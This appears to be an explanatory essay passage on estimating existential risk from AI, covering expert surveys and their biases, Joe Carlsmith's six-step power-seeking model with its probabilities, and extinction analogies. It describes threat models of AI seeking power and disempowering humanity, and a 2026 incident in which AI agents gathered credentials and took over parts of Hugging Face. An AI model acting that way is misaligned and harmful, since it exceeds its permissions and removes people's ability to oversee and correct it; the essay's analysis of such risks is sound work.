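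Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took a "doomer" point of view, and that some asked people to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the results would look too gloomy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The researchers who ran the survey also think it under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The net effect of these biases on the results is unknown.

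Estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked, much as extinction rates depend on which animals are counted. Organisers of a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents thought it was low, and others said that people know too little to estimate it.

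Some who do give a number would agree with that last group. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The survey figures are therefore good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of its size.

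### Carlsmith's six steps

Breaking the risk into steps at least shows how an estimate was reached. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith gave a probability for each step happening by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
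| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building one that is unsafe but still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This goes far enough to disempower all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

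Multiplying the six gives 5.1 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the total is very sensitive to the probabilities in the table. If each were ten percentage points higher (with the last one capped at 100), the total would be about 13 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.6 per cent. Reviewers who worked through the same steps reached totals from far below 1 per cent to above 75 per cent. The estimate also covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions. It leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to kill on purpose, so the total risk from AI could be higher.

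The steps can be compared with new evidence one at a time, unlike a single overall guess. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) did this with claims closely based on Carlsmith's, and found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a way its developers had not intended. The agents that gathered credentials and took over parts of Hugging Face in 2026 are arguably such an example, though the damage was far below $1 trillion. The incident is a reason to raise the fourth probability, but it provides much less evidence about the fifth.

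### Where the animals come in

Extinction analogies are mainly relevant to Carlsmith's fifth step, because they concern what happens to a weaker party once a stronger one is working against its interests. Even there the evidence is mixed, since the extinction of North America's large mammals is a reason to raise his 40 per cent estimate, while humanity's numbers and ability to fight back are reasons to lower it.

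If somebody found the comparison so convincing that they raised the fifth step to 100 per cent and left the others alone, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5.1 to 12.8 per cent. If they thought the comparison hopeless and cut the step to 10 per cent, the total would fall to 1.3 per cent. The analogy can therefore change the estimate a lot, but it cannot by itself move it to near certainty or to zero.

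Nearly all surviving large land mammals live where people allow them to, so a base rate drawn from animals would be higher for disempowerment than for extinction. Carlsmith's fifth step and the AI Impacts question both include disempowerment. Checking either against extinction rates would therefore understate the danger, even if AI were to humans as humans are to animals.

Analogies can also influence a survey without anyone noticing. A researcher who answers 10 per cent may be thinking of gorillas, or may have heard the comparison often enough for it to shape the guess. Citing the survey and the gorillas as separate evidence would then count the same argument twice. Carlsmith's table makes that mistake easier to avoid, since each piece of evidence has to go beside a particular step. Extinct animals provide no evidence about the third step, how hard it is to build a safe system, because they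 did not design the humans who hunted them. Yet halving the probability of that step would reduce his total exactly as much as halving the fifth.
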